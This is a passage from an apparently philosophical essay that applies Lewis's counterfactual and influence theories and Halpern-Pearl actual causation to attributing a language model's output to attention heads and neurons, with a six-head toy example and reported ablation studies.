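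The number of small contributors also depends on the activation function, the function that sets a neuron's output. Two of Oskin's variants differed only in this function. One used softplus, whose output is always above zero, so every neuron contributes at least a little. The other used ReLU, whose output is exactly zero whenever the neuron's input is negative. The net counts were similar, at 36 components with softplus and 32 with ReLU, but the absolute counts were 16,403 and 3,133. The ReLU model predicted text somewhat less well. Still, thousands of the components in the softplus model's absolute count may be there only because its neurons can never output exactly zero.

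The small contributions are part of the sum, so their size alone doesn't make them spurious. But many of them have little to do with the particular prompt, and a complete list of causes doesn't separate these from the rest.

### What a complete list explains

The best reason to choose the exact logit is that it loses no information. Given every component's contribution to every token's logit, a researcher can calculate the logits, the gap between any two of them, and which token has the highest. She can't recover the contributions from knowing only that "Paris" was the top token.

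She can also rank the components, and Oskin found that the ranking predicts the effect of removing each one. A token lost about a third of a logit when he removed a component credited with less than 5 percent of its support, about four fifths of a logit when the share was 5 to 15 percent, and more than two logits when it was above 15 percent. The correlation was 0.60, so the ranking is informative but far from exact, partly because the rest of the network makes up for some of the loss.

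The sign of a component's contribution also matters. Oskin compared three ways of choosing which components to remove, and measured how far the predicted token's logit fell relative to the average change in all the other logits. When he removed 64 components, the ratio was 5.5 if he chose them by signed contribution, 3.2 by absolute contribution and 2.7 by how strongly they fired. Choosing by absolute contribution can include components that were lowering the token's logit, and removing those can raise it.

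The exact logit also doesn't require a threshold for what counts as making a difference. A component that contributes a lot still gets credit even if it doesn't change the top token on its own, which avoids the problem that Heimersheim and Nanda see in all-or-nothing measures.

A list of 46,080 causes, or even 23,971, hardly helps anyone understand why the model output "Paris". Oskin writes of such counts that "A number that size is not an explanation of anything." The list becomes useful when someone shortens it, but using the exact logit as the effect doesn't help them decide how many causes to keep.

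Oskin's limit of 90 percent seems safe because the net count depends little on it. A limit of 80 percent gives about four fifths as many components, and a limit of 99 percent gives at most a quarter more. But the count is stable partly because the largest contributions add up to the whole net long before all the positive contributions are counted. With the 2,000 extra components, the top four heads supply 105 percent of the net.

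Other decisions matter more. The choice of total changed the baseline's count by a factor of 452. When Oskin counted whole heads instead of their channels, the median fell from 53 components to 24, and attention's share rose from 27 to 45 percent. Similarly, the number of causes of Mackie's flattened chestnut would depend on how we divided the hammer-head into parts, even though the blow would be the same.

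He could also have made the list longer by including the components that the listed ones depend on. He traced the main inputs of the 53 components, then the main inputs of those, and continued until he found nothing new. This gave a median of 736 components, or 1.6 percent of the baseline. On Lewis's theory, causes can work through chains, so these earlier components are also causes of the logit. Leaving them out favours late layers. The later half of the baseline got about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed the prediction only slightly more often, in 32 percent of cases compared with 29 percent for the earlier half.

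Any cut-off also changes what the list explains. For the six heads, a limit of 90 percent of the net keeps H6, H1, H2 and H3 and drops H5. But H5 made the difference between 13.2 and 13.3, so a researcher who drops it treats 13.2 as close enough and explains why the logit was about that high, not why it had its exact value. That is a less fragile effect, and she has to say how much the logit could change before it counted as a different effect. Lewis thought this question had no definite answer for events in general. With a language model, she can at least look for a point at which a change in the logit makes a further difference, such as a different word in the output.

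## The top token as the effect

A natural choice for that point is where another token gets the highest logit. Suppose a researcher wants to explain only why the model output "Paris", not its exact logit. With "Rome" at 10, the logit for "Paris" could have been 13.3, 11 or 10.1, and the effect would have been the same. Lewis's question therefore has a definite answer here, because the effect is different exactly when another token has the highest logit.

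The drawback is that the researcher can no longer measure each component's contribution separately. Removing any one of the six heads leaves "Paris" as the top token, so she has to remove several at once and see whether the top token changes.

### From a sum to a vote

When the model picks the token with the highest logit, a head affects the choice only by changing the gap between "Paris" and its rivals. H1 and H2 each widen the gap over "Rome" by 2, H3 by 1.5 and H5 by 0.1. H4 narrows it by 0.5, and the rest of the network narrows it by 1.8. H6 adds 3 to both logits, so it leaves the gap unchanged.

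Without H1, H2 and H3, "Rome" leads "Paris" by 2.2. The three heads contribute unequal amounts in favor of "Paris", which wins if their total exceeds 2.2. Any two are enough, but no single head is. Together the three contribute 5.5, which is enough above 2.2 that removing any one of them doesn't change the output.

| Heads removed | Paris logit | Rome logit | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 9.3 | 10 | Rome |
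| H1 and H3 | 9.8 | 10 | Rome |
| H2 and H3 | 9.8 | 10 | Rome |
| H1, H3 and H4 | 10.3 | 10 | Paris |
| H6, H1 and H2 | 6.3 | 7 | Rome |
| All except H1 | 7.2 | 7 | Paris |
| All except H3 | 6.7 | 7 | Rome |

The minimal flipping sets are {H1, H2}, {H1, H3} and {H2, H3}, since removing only one member of a pair leaves "Paris" on top. Every other flipping set contains one of these pairs, but a set can contain one and still not flip the output. For example, removing H1 and H3 puts "Rome" ahead by 0.2, but removing H4 as well shifts the difference by 0.5 in favor of "Paris", which puts "Paris" back on top.

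The heads also rank differently now. H6 drops from first place to no influence. H3 contributes a quarter less than H1 but can replace it in any of the winning pairs. H5 never affects the top token, because its contribution of 0.1 is too small to change the winner, whichever of the other five heads are kept (32 possible combinations).

A head's importance also depends on the rival token. Suppose the rest of the network gave "Rome" 8.5 instead of 7. The logit for "Rome" would rise to 11.5, while the logit for "Paris" would still be 13.3, with the same contributions. Removing H1 or H2 alone would then change the output, but removing H3 alone would not. H1 would have become necessary even though its own contributions had not changed.

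### Each head, none of them, or only the pairs

If we go by simple dependence, none of the six heads caused the output. Bernstein calls the same result unacceptable for two rocks that hit a window together, because it leaves the shattering without any causes. Simple dependence still gives the right answer to some practical questions, such as whether disabling H1 will stop the model from saying "Paris" (it won't). But an explanation that counts none of the heads as a cause is incomplete, because removing them together changes the output.

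We could instead say that H1, H2 and H3 are each a cause. They all pushed the output the same way, and we see no reason in the run to single out one or two of them. Lewis allowed this answer for the two rocks. But each head then counts as a cause even though the effect would have occurred without it, so we need some other reason to exclude H5, which also pushed towards "Paris".

Lewis's other option was to call only the combination a cause. This preserves the link between causation and dependence, because the output does depend on the combination. But two rocks make only one combination, while the three heads make three overlapping pairs, all active in the same run. We could avoid choosing among the pairs by naming all three heads as the cause, but that would include more heads than it takes to change the output.

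### Dependence under a contingency

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more formal way to decide such cases. On their approach, something can be a cause even if the effect doesn't depend on it in the actual circumstances. The effect only has to depend on it under a permitted "contingency", meaning a setting of some of the other factors. Bernstein traces this approach partly to Stephen Yablo, who had suggested holding certain factors fixed when asking what would have happened without the cause.

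Suzy and Billy show why that helps. Bernstein gives the case as a set of equations, which in words are:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws it.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not hit.
- The target shatters if either rock hits.

Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, neither rock hits and nothing shatters, so her throw is a cause. Taking away Billy's throw changes nothing, whatever else we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits. This gives the right answer without treating the shattering as a fragile event. Researchers do something similar when they measure a head's direct effect. They hold later components at their recorded outputs, including any that would have compensated for the head's removal.

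Which of the six heads are causes depends on which contingencies we permit. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions let a contingency change other factors as well as hold them fixed. Suppose we remove H2. "Paris" is still the top token, but its lead now depends on H1, so H1 is a cause. H2 and H3 qualify in the same way. H5 and H6 don't, because no contingency makes the output depend on them. If H1 and H3 are absent, the top token can depend on H4, but H4's presence then makes it "Rome", so H4 is not a cause of "Paris".

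In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a measure of degree. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give the formula:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other factors that we must change before the effect depends on the candidate. If the effect already depends on it, k is 0 and the candidate's responsibility is 1. In an election won eleven votes to none, we have to switch five other votes before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is one sixth. For H1, H2 and H3, we have to remove one other head, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of one half, while the other three have none.

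Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that a contingency can only hold other factors at their actual values. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use this version, which has three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. Changing the cause, while holding some set of other factors (possibly none) at their actual values, changes the outcome.
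3. No smaller part of the cause meets the second condition.

No single head passes this test. When we remove H1, holding H2 at its actual output makes no difference, because H2's output wasn't going to change anyway. The pairs do pass. The causes of "Paris" are exactly the three minimal flipping sets, and H1 is only part of a cause.

Under simple dependence, no head is a cause of the output. Under the earlier definitions each head is a cause, and under the revised one only the combination is. These tests all use the same facts about which removals change the output, so a researcher who reports the flipping sets gives readers what they need to apply any of them. Degrees of responsibility alone would give readers less information. For example, if {H1, H3} were not a flipping set but the other two pairs still were, all three heads would still have a responsibility of one half.

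The measure also gives H1 and H3 equal responsibility, because it depends only on the smallest contingency and not on how many others would work. Urbaniak and colleagues see a general problem with asking only whether some contingency exists. Suppose someone drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In a second case, the match falls 200 feet away and lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump. Some contingency makes the dropped match a cause in both cases, but the second fire needed a freak accident. Their own measure therefore averages over contingencies, using weights the analyst chooses.

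A simple version of this idea gives equal weight to all 32 ways of keeping or removing the other heads. This does distinguish the heads, since adding H1 changes the top token to "Paris" in 16 of the 32 cases and adding H3 does so in only 8. But there is no neutral choice of weights, and in most of these cases the network is in a state it would never reach on its own.

### Computing causes of a classification

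Trying every combination is easy with six heads but soon becomes impossible as the number of heads grows. Strobel and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds every minimal cause of a network's output under the revised definition. These causes are input features rather than network components, and the user must supply a causal model of how the features affect one another.

In their example, a small network predicts how likely a loan applicant is to default, and a bank classifies any applicant with a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. One applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, and scores 0.66. The algorithm finds two separate causes of the high-risk classification. One is high expenses, because changing that feature lowers the score to 0.41. The other is negative cashflow, which counts as a cause only under a contingency. In the causal model, removing the negative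 cashflow would also give the applicant unsecured exposure, and the classification would stay the same. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, removing the negative cashflow lowers the score below 0.5.

The algorithm saves time by testing many contingencies at once. For each candidate cause, it starts without deciding which other features to hold fixed and which to leave free to change. It then calculates a range that must contain every score the network could give. The candidate is discarded if the whole range is at or above 0.5 and passes if the whole range is below 0.5. Otherwise, the algorithm picks an undecided feature and repeats the calculation twice, once with that feature held fixed and once with it free to change. It tries the smallest candidates first, so it can skip any set that contains a cause it has already found.

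On artificial test problems, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 features within three minutes, but none with 34. The worst case grows roughly as three to the power of the number of features, so an exact search over the 46,080 components of Oskin's baseline is infeasible. In 69 percent of the runs it completed, the algorithm found more than one minimal cause, as there are for the six heads. It found none in 18 percent.

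The researcher must still decide which outputs count as the same outcome. In the loan example, all scores of 0.5 or more count as the same outcome. In the artificial problems, Strobel and colleagues included any output within 0.3 of the actual one. With a range of zero, the effect would have been the exact output. They describe how to group outputs as a modelling choice separate from the rest of their method, so the formal definition of a cause doesn't settle whether to explain a logit or a token.

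### Removing components until the token changes

Oskin used a search that takes much less compute on whole language models. He ranked the components by their contribution to the predicted token's logit, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on until a different token came first. In the baseline, this took a median of 13 components. Removing equal numbers of random components changed the token at most 5 percent of the time. The medians for the twelve models from other developers ranged from 6 in OPT to 34 in Mistral 7B.

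A median of 13 means that for at least half of these predictions, removing the top twelve contributors would not change the token the model outputs. Surplus support is one reason, and self-repair is another. When Oskin removed 4, 16 or 64 components from the baseline, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions.

These 13 components may not be a minimal flipping set, since a smaller one may exist that doesn't follow the ranking. If we apply the same procedure to the six heads, we remove H6 first, then H1 and H2, and "Rome" becomes the top token at the third step. The procedure returns all three heads, although removing H1 and H2 would have been enough.

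The procedure shows that the last component it removes is decisive once the others are gone. In a typical prediction, the top token stays the same when twelve components are removed and changes when the thirteenth is removed, giving the thirteenth a responsibility of at least one thirteenth on Chockler and Halpern's measure. The procedure doesn't establish this for any of the first twelve, because nobody has checked whether the token would stay the same if that component were kept and the other twelve removed.

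The median also leaves out predictions that no removal from the list could change. These made up as many as 14 percent of the predictions in Mistral 7B, but none in the two Llama models.

Occasionally, removing a single component is enough to change the top token. Oskin traces the prediction of "have" after "When everything is going well then you just", where removing one attention channel in the second layer changes the output. That channel feeds a neuron near the top of the network, which feeds another neuron that strongly promotes "have". Simple dependence may be enough to identify a cause here because "have", with a probability of only 0.33, had a small lead over other tokens.

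### Keeping only a few components

Oskin also ran the opposite test. At the position where the model makes its prediction, he kept a small set of components, set all the others to zero, and let the kept ones recompute their outputs. The set was sufficient if the model still output the same token. In the baseline, the smallest sufficient sets he found had a median size of 8 out of 46,080 components.

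He found them with a search that starts with the components from the removal test. If these don't produce the token, it is usually because some of them depend on earlier components that are missing, so the search restores those until the token is produced. It then drops every component that isn't needed to produce the token.

Eight components chosen at random produced the right token in none of 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors did so in only 7 percent. A large set isn't always enough either, since failed searches had put back an average of 489 components. The token a set produces also depends on the context. When Oskin kept a set at a position in another text, where the full model predicted something else, the original token came out only 7 percent of the time.

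Different searches often find different sets. Oskin repeated the search from a random starting set and reached a sufficient set in 85 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent for the original search, with the same median size. He compared each pair of results by their Jaccard index, the number of components two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.31, which for two sets of six means sharing about three components. Random sets of these sizes would score 0.0004. But a fifth of the pairs had no components in common.

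He takes this as a sign of overdetermination, since the model contains more than one set that can produce the answer alone. The six-head example gives some reason for caution. If we keep the rest of the network but only H1 among the heads, "Paris" wins by 7.2 to 7. It also wins with only H2, so the two heads are separate sufficient sets. In the actual run, though, H4 was pushing against "Paris", and neither H1 nor H2 could have put it on top without help from the other or from H3. The test removes H4 along with the other heads, so it shows that either set could produce the token in a nearly empty network. This is weaker than showing that either would have produced it in the network as it was.

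This also helps explain how a sufficient set can be smaller than the set whose removal changes the token. A researcher has to remove all the surplus support to change the token. When she tests for sufficiency, she removes most of the opposition too, so she needs to keep only enough support to outweigh what is left. H3 belongs to two of the three minimal flipping sets but to no minimal sufficient set, because it is too weak to produce the token alone and unnecessary when H1 or H2 is present.

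Oskin checked whether his result depends on zeroing out the network. He replaced the zeros with a fixed linear map's predictions of what each layer would normally add, and ran a somewhat different search. It found a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros. So small sufficient sets still exist under more normal conditions, although their exact size depends on the method.

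The search has other limits:

- It checks every step against the known answer, so it can show that a sufficient set exists but can't predict one in advance.
- It doesn't prove that a set is the smallest possible, and every size is only an upper bound.
- It empties just one position. The rest of the text goes through the network normally, and the attention channels that remain can still use the results.
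- It doesn't always succeed. The median set in Qwen2.5 7B had only two components, but the search worked for just 32 of 60 predictions, and these may have been the easier ones.

Oskin also excluded the 12 percent of baseline predictions that came out right with no components kept at all.

### Votes for facts and sums

In a 2024 study, Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components each raise the right answer's logit, they differ in which other tokens they raise, and their sum favours the right answer even where some of them alone would not. In a real model, they found heads that respond to the subject, heads that respond to the relation, "mixed" heads that respond to both, and MLPs that raise many answers of the requested kind without favouring the right one.

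Some of these contributions support tokens that don't answer the prompt. One head adds support for "basketball" whenever the subject is Michael Jordan, even if the prompt asks which country he is from. But the components that respond to "country" don't support "basketball", so it usually isn't the top token.

Additive support does not have to be redundant. Chughtai and colleagues imagine a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias favours "false" by 1.5. For the number 12, "true" wins by 2 to 1.5. Removing either circuit makes "false" win, so the answer depends on each circuit. The six heads, by contrast, supply more support than is needed for "Paris" to win.

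Their results for real models don't settle how often such a surplus occurs. Most of the mechanisms could not produce the answer alone, but this doesn't help settle the question, because the same is true of both the divisibility circuits and the six heads. They also counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest logits, so in some of their cases the supported token wasn't the top one. And their definition excludes components that merely duplicate each other, as H1 and H2 do.

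Some components also suppress correct predictions. Lv and Chen (2024) report in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* that the final layer did so in all the models they studied, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

The additive pattern extends beyond facts. Oskin compared each contributing component's output with the direction that would best promote the predicted token. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a typical contributor scored 0.07 and the strongest 0.16, but their combined output scored 0.45. He concludes that no component selects the answer on its own.

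Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in how four language models do arithmetic, though most of their detailed results come from Llama3-8B. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to different properties, such as whether a number is even. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 only slightly, but together they make it the top token. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

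They then removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time and tested prompts to which that heuristic applied. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, so most answers stayed correct. They say this is because some neurons don't respond to every prompt they should and because the other heuristics still support the answer. When they removed neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a given prompt, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero. We would expect this if the answers had more support than they needed, although the experiments did not look for the smallest set of neurons that changes each answer.

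Accuracy in these tests depends on the top token, but Nikankin and colleagues used a different measure when they first isolated the part of the model that does arithmetic. They divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit and rescaled the result so that 1 meant the full model's performance. The part they isolated scored 0.96, which they describe as 96 percent of the model's performance. But a high score doesn't guarantee the right output. With H1 and H3 removed, "Paris" has 98 percent of the highest logit, or 0.92 after the same rescaling, but the model outputs "Rome".

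They also looked at why the model sometimes gets a sum wrong, including whether too few heuristics applied to those prompts. The 50 prompts it got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average than the 50 it got right, but these neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. So the combined contribution of the neurons supporting an answer explains at least part of why it wins or loses, but the number of neurons doesn't.

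## Lewis's account of causation as influence

The tests so far all compare the model's actual run with one in which a component is missing. But a head could also be present and act differently. For example, H1 could have added 1 to the logit for "Paris", subtracted 2, or supported "Rome" instead. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis defines causation in terms of a range of changes like these.

Lewis was partly responding to a puzzle about what it means for an event not to occur. To decide whether the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, the simple theory tells us to look at the possible world most like ours in which that throw doesn't occur. If throws are fairly fragile events, so that a slightly different throw counts as a different event, this is a world where Suzy throws almost exactly as she did. Her rock then breaks the bottle in almost the same way, and her actual throw seems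 to have made no difference. Lewis thinks we instead imagine a history with no such throw and nothing similar in its place, much as a researcher does when she sets an attention head's output to zero.

Lewis could have written that instruction into the theory, as he had suggested in 1986. Instead, he treated causes as he already treated effects, by considering their alterations. The cause may be absent from some of these alterations, but it doesn't have to be.

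### The definition

Let C and E be distinct events that both happened. C influences E if and only if:

1. C has a substantial range of different, not-too-distant alterations, C₁, C₂, …, one of which actually occurred.
2. E has a range of alterations, E₁, E₂, …, at least some of which differ.
3. For each number i, if Cᵢ had occurred, Eᵢ would have occurred.

C causes E if and only if a chain of influence, with one or more steps, leads from C to E.

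Lewis gives no number for "substantial" and no measure for "not-too-distant". The second phrase matters for Billy because a large enough alteration of his throw would change the shattering. If he had thrown early enough for his rock to arrive first, it would have broken the bottle. In a footnote to the longer version of *Causation as Influence*, Lewis says we should set such alterations aside as too distant when comparing the two throws. He hopes the definition is vague only where our ordinary idea of a cause is vague too.

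The words "at least some of which differ" make the definition easier to satisfy. Many alterations of C can lead to the same alteration of E, which Lewis calls funneling, as long as not all of them do. Simple dependence, with only two different outcomes for E, therefore still counts as influence. In an example Lewis takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would otherwise have stopped a bomber. Small changes in how he shoots make practically no difference to the bombing, but if he misses, there is no bombing. The alterations of E also don't have to resemble the alterations of C that lead to them, and nothing has to travel from C to E.

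In the simple theory, we ask whether E would have occurred without C, and the answer is yes or no. Lewis now asks whether, when and how E would have occurred for each of many ways C might have occurred. He compares this to exploring a strange machine by wiggling one part at a time and watching what else wiggles. We can't change past events, but an oracle could tell us what would have happened if they had been different. Researchers who study a language model come close to having this oracle, since they can rerun the model with changes.

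### Suzy, Billy and two officers

If Suzy's rock had been heavier, or if she had thrown a little sooner or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made practically no difference, because his rock arrived after the bottle had broken. So Suzy's throw influenced the shattering and Billy's did not. This holds even if their throws were so alike that the bottle would have shattered in almost the same way without hers, the case that was a problem for fragile events and for Paul's correction.

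Lewis also wanted to cover a kind of preemption that Schaffer had discovered. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and their soldiers hear both and advance. The soldiers know they must obey the senior officer if the orders conflict, so they advance because of the major's order, which Lewis says trumps the sergeant's. But they would have advanced without it, because the sergeant gave the same order.

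Trumping is a problem for theories on which a backup isn't a cause because its chain is interrupted. Billy's rock never hits the bottle, but for all we know, the sergeant's order affects the soldiers exactly as it would have if the major had been silent. This is why Lewis gave up quasi-dependence, the theory that Williamson prefers. If the major had been silent, the sergeant's order would have been a straightforward cause of the advance. Since the same chain of events takes place when the major shouts, quasi-dependence wrongly implies that the sergeant's order is a cause in that case too.

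We can distinguish the two officers' influence by altering their orders. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" while the sergeant shouted "Advance!", the soldiers would have retreated. If the sergeant had shouted "Retreat!" while the major shouted "Advance!", the soldiers would have advanced as before.

Simon Keller objected with a variation on this case. The sergeant is in a better position to see danger, and the soldiers know it. When both officers shout "Retreat!", the soldiers retreat because they infer from the sergeant's order that they are in danger. If he had given any other order, they would not have inferred danger and would have obeyed the major. So the sergeant's order caused the retreat, although changing it seems to make no difference to what the soldiers do.

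Lewis replies that the soldiers think this is one of the rare times when they should obey the sergeant. We can hold that thought fixed while we change his order, and then their response changes too. The definition allows this because it isn't restricted to the alterations closest to what happened. The reply gives the right verdict, but it's hard to see how we would know to hold that thought fixed unless we already believed the sergeant's order was the cause.

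### More and less of a cause

The definition does not by itself exclude spurious causes such as the dinner and the distant planet. Lewis first answers that we can ignore negligible differences, just as we rightly say that a box has nothing in it even if it contains a little dust. If we had some strange reason to care about such tiny differences, he thinks we would be right to count everything that made a tiny difference as a joint cause.

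This isn't enough, because taking away a genuine cause doesn't always make a large difference, as the two nearly identical throws show. Lewis therefore compares degrees of influence. The degree depends on how many alterations of the cause there are, how far they are from each other and from what happened, and how much the resulting effects differ. He doesn't combine these into a single number, but Suzy's throw is much more of a cause than Billy's on all of them. When we say that hers was the cause and his wasn't, we describe a big difference of degree as if it were all or nothing, which Lewis considers harmless.

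If Billy's throw made about as much difference as Suzy's, Lewis would call it a joint cause rather than a mere backup.

Degrees of influence are harder to apply to the six heads. Lewis's alterations of the effect are always maximally specific, so if the effect is the model's output, we have to look at the exact logits. (This doesn't commit us to saying that a different logit would have been a different event.) Changing any head's output changes a logit, so every head has some influence. But adding 1 to either H1's or H5's contribution raises the "Paris" logit by 1. By this measure, the two heads have equal influence, although H5 contributed a twentieth as much as H1.

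H1 has more influence than H5 only if its output could more easily have been very different. Suppose each head's contribution could have been anything from zero to twice its actual size. H1 could have moved the "Paris" logit across a range of 4, and H5 across a range of only 0.2. To justify such ranges, a researcher has to know how much each head's output varies, which she can measure in a real model.

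### Reversing a head

To apply Lewis's test to the top token, we have to ignore the logits and treat the token as the whole effect. This is closer to how he treats absences than to how he treats a shattering. If a vaccine prevents a disease, the disease can't be absent in many slightly different ways, so we should expect many alterations of the cause to lead to exactly the same result.

Removing H1 leaves "Paris" on top, but a larger change to H1 can put "Rome" on top. If H1 had subtracted 2 from the logit for "Paris" instead of adding 2, the logit would have been 9.3, and "Rome" would have won by 0.7. The table shows the result of reversing each head's contribution in turn. Its last column shows how low each head's contribution to "Paris" could fall before "Rome" would win, with everything else unchanged.

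| Head reversed | Paris logit | Rome logit | Margin | Top token | Rome wins if the head adds less to Paris than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 9.3 | 10 | −0.7 | Rome | −1.3 |
| H2 | 9.3 | 10 | −0.7 | Rome | −1.3 |
| H3 | 10.3 | 10 | 0.3 | Paris | −1.8 |
| H4 | 14.3 | 10 | 4.3 | Paris | −3.8 |
| H5 | 13.1 | 10 | 3.1 | Paris | −3.2 |
| H6 | 7.3 | 4 | 3.3 | Paris | never, if it adds the same to both |

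If reversing a head counts as a near enough alteration, H1 and H2 influence the top token and H3 does not. If we allow only removals and smaller changes, none of the six heads influences the top token. If we allow H3's contribution to fall to −2, H3 influences it too.

The answer also depends on how we measure distance. If we measure it in logits, each of H1 to H5 would have to change by more than 3.3, the whole margin, to change the token, so either all five influence the token or none does. If we measure the change as a share of the head's actual contribution, H1 and H2 need to change by more than 165 percent, H3 by more than 220 percent and H5 by more than 3,300 percent. Reversing a head's contribution is a 200 percent change, so it changes the token only for H1 and H2.

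A researcher can avoid choosing a percentage by using outputs that the head produces on other prompts. Suppose that H1, given a prompt about the Colosseum, adds 2 to "Rome" and nothing to "Paris". If she puts that output into the Eiffel Tower run, the logits are 11.3 for "Paris" and 12 for "Rome", so "Rome" wins by 0.7, as it did with the reversal. This is like having the major shout "Retreat!" instead of saying nothing. It also seems the most defensible choice, because the head actually produces the substituted output, though the researcher still has to decide which other prompts are similar enough.

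Lewis met the same problem in a case from Michael McDermott. A fielder catches a ball that was heading towards a window, but there is a high, thick wall between him and the window. Lewis says that whether the catch kept the window from breaking depends on our mood. The catch helped to protect the window if we are willing to consider flights that would have taken the ball over the wall or through it, but not if we think such flights too far-fetched. He sees it as an advantage that his theory leaves the question open where we are undecided. For the six heads, the surplus support for "Paris" corresponds to the wall. But a researcher who reports that H1 caused "Paris" can't leave the answer to her readers' mood, so she has to say which alterations she used.

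Lewis's theory also wasn't designed for symmetrical cases like H1 and H2, which he set aside. His remark about joint causes is the closest he comes to judging such a case, since H1 and H2 make exactly the same difference, but he was discussing how the bottle shattered as well as whether it did. If reversals set the limit, H1 and H2 are joint causes of "Paris" but H3 is not, even though removing H3 together with either of them makes "Rome" win.

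### Chains of influence

One event can influence a second, and the second a third, without the first influencing the third. Lewis illustrates this with a case from Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do what she wants, and leaves him alone. If she had seen anything else, she would have taken control of his brain and produced the same behaviour. Jones's initial brain state doesn't influence his behaviour, because every alteration of it leads to the same result. But he acted by himself, so his initial brain state must have been a cause of his behaviour.

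Lewis finds the missing step just after the neuroscientist reads Jones's brain. This step is a combined state, consisting of Jones's brain state at that time and the neuroscientist's decision not to intervene. Jones's initial brain state influences the combined state, since a different reading would have changed the neuroscientist's decision. The combined state influences Jones's behaviour, since by then it is too late for the neuroscientist to intervene. Jones's initial state therefore causes his behaviour through these two steps.

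Critics reply that chains make almost anything a cause. In another of McDermott's cases, a dog bites off a man's right forefinger, so he uses his left hand to set off a bomb. The bite caused him to use his left hand, which caused the explosion, so the bite would count as a cause of the explosion.

In Hall's version with neurons, C excites D, which would make E fire, and E would stop F from firing. But C also excites B, which keeps E from firing, so F fires. C could never have stopped F, because whenever C excites D it also excites B, which blocks E. Yet C caused B to fire, B kept E silent, and E's silence allowed F to fire.

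Lewis accepts both results. The explosion would have happened one way or another, and the bite determined how. He thinks we resist calling the bite a cause because we confuse what usually helps with what helped this time, or because we still expect an effect to depend on its cause. He adds that historians trace causal chains this way all the time, and could say little about distant causes if they had to know what would have happened otherwise.

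His reply works less well for the six heads. H5 influences the logit for "Paris", since changing H5's output changes the logit. The logit influences the top token, at least if a fall of more than 3.3 counts as a near enough change, since "Rome" would then be the top token. Lewis's definition allows chains of influence, so H5 is a cause of "Paris". By the same argument, so are H4, which opposed "Paris", and H6, which favoured neither city. Even if the effect is only the top token, we therefore get the same long list of causes as we did for the exact logit.

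*Causation as Influence* contains a way to avoid this. Lewis notes that an apparent causal chain may be broken in the middle, because the first event causes a middle event D rather than X, while D rather than Y causes the last event. Head H5 caused the logit to be 13.3 rather than 13.2, but "Paris" was the top token because the logit was 13.3 rather than below 10. These contrasts differ, so the two steps don't form a chain. Lewis thought of contrasts as limits on which alterations are relevant. A researcher who uses them has to specify which alterations of the logit are relevant, as well as which alterations of the head.

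### Counterexamples

Lewis discusses a puzzle about two opaque objects, one above the other, between the sun and the ground. Either alone would cast the same shadow. The upper one stops all the light, but the lower one would have stopped it anyway. Lewis thinks we can give either answer about whether the upper one casts the shadow, just as we can for the catch and the wall. Sayan argues in *Casting a Shadow on Lewis's Theory of Causation* that one of the objects is responsible and that the case is a counterexample to the theory. If he is right, Lewis's theory is vague about a case that has a definite answer.

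Michael Strevens proposed a case in which the cause seems to have no influence. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, while Sylvie aims to hit it after two ricochets. The balls collide and swap paths, so Sylvie's ball flies straight into the jar and breaks it. If she had fired slightly later or in a slightly different direction, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have broken the jar in exactly the same way.

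Sungho Choi answered that a chain still connects her shot to the jar. If her ball had been a little heavier just before the collision, the balls would still have collided and the jar would have shattered differently. This makes her shot count as a cause, but perhaps less of one than it should be, because many small changes to Bruno's shot affect the jar and hardly any changes to hers do. Lewis doesn't say how to work out the degree of influence along a chain, so it isn't clear how her shot could rank as highly as Bruno's under the theory.

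Strevens concluded that causing an event and influencing it are different relations, and that what caused an event depends heavily on how we individuate it, a dependence Lewis had hoped to avoid. The six heads give Strevens some support, since we had to decide whether the effect was a logit or a token before we could get any answer from the definition.

Schaffer tried to show that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Pam has a single button, and Bob, in another room, has a huge switchboard. Pam presses her button, which electrocutes Vic, while Bob just watches. If she had pressed it a millisecond later, Bob would have electrocuted Vic at the same time and in the same way. If she had pressed it any earlier, it would not have worked, and Bob would have done the same. No change to what Pam did would make any difference to Vic. But Bob could have used his switchboard to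 change the electrocution in many ways, so his watching seems to have more influence than her pressing. Kvart also described a case in which something that isn't a cause has more influence than the actual cause.

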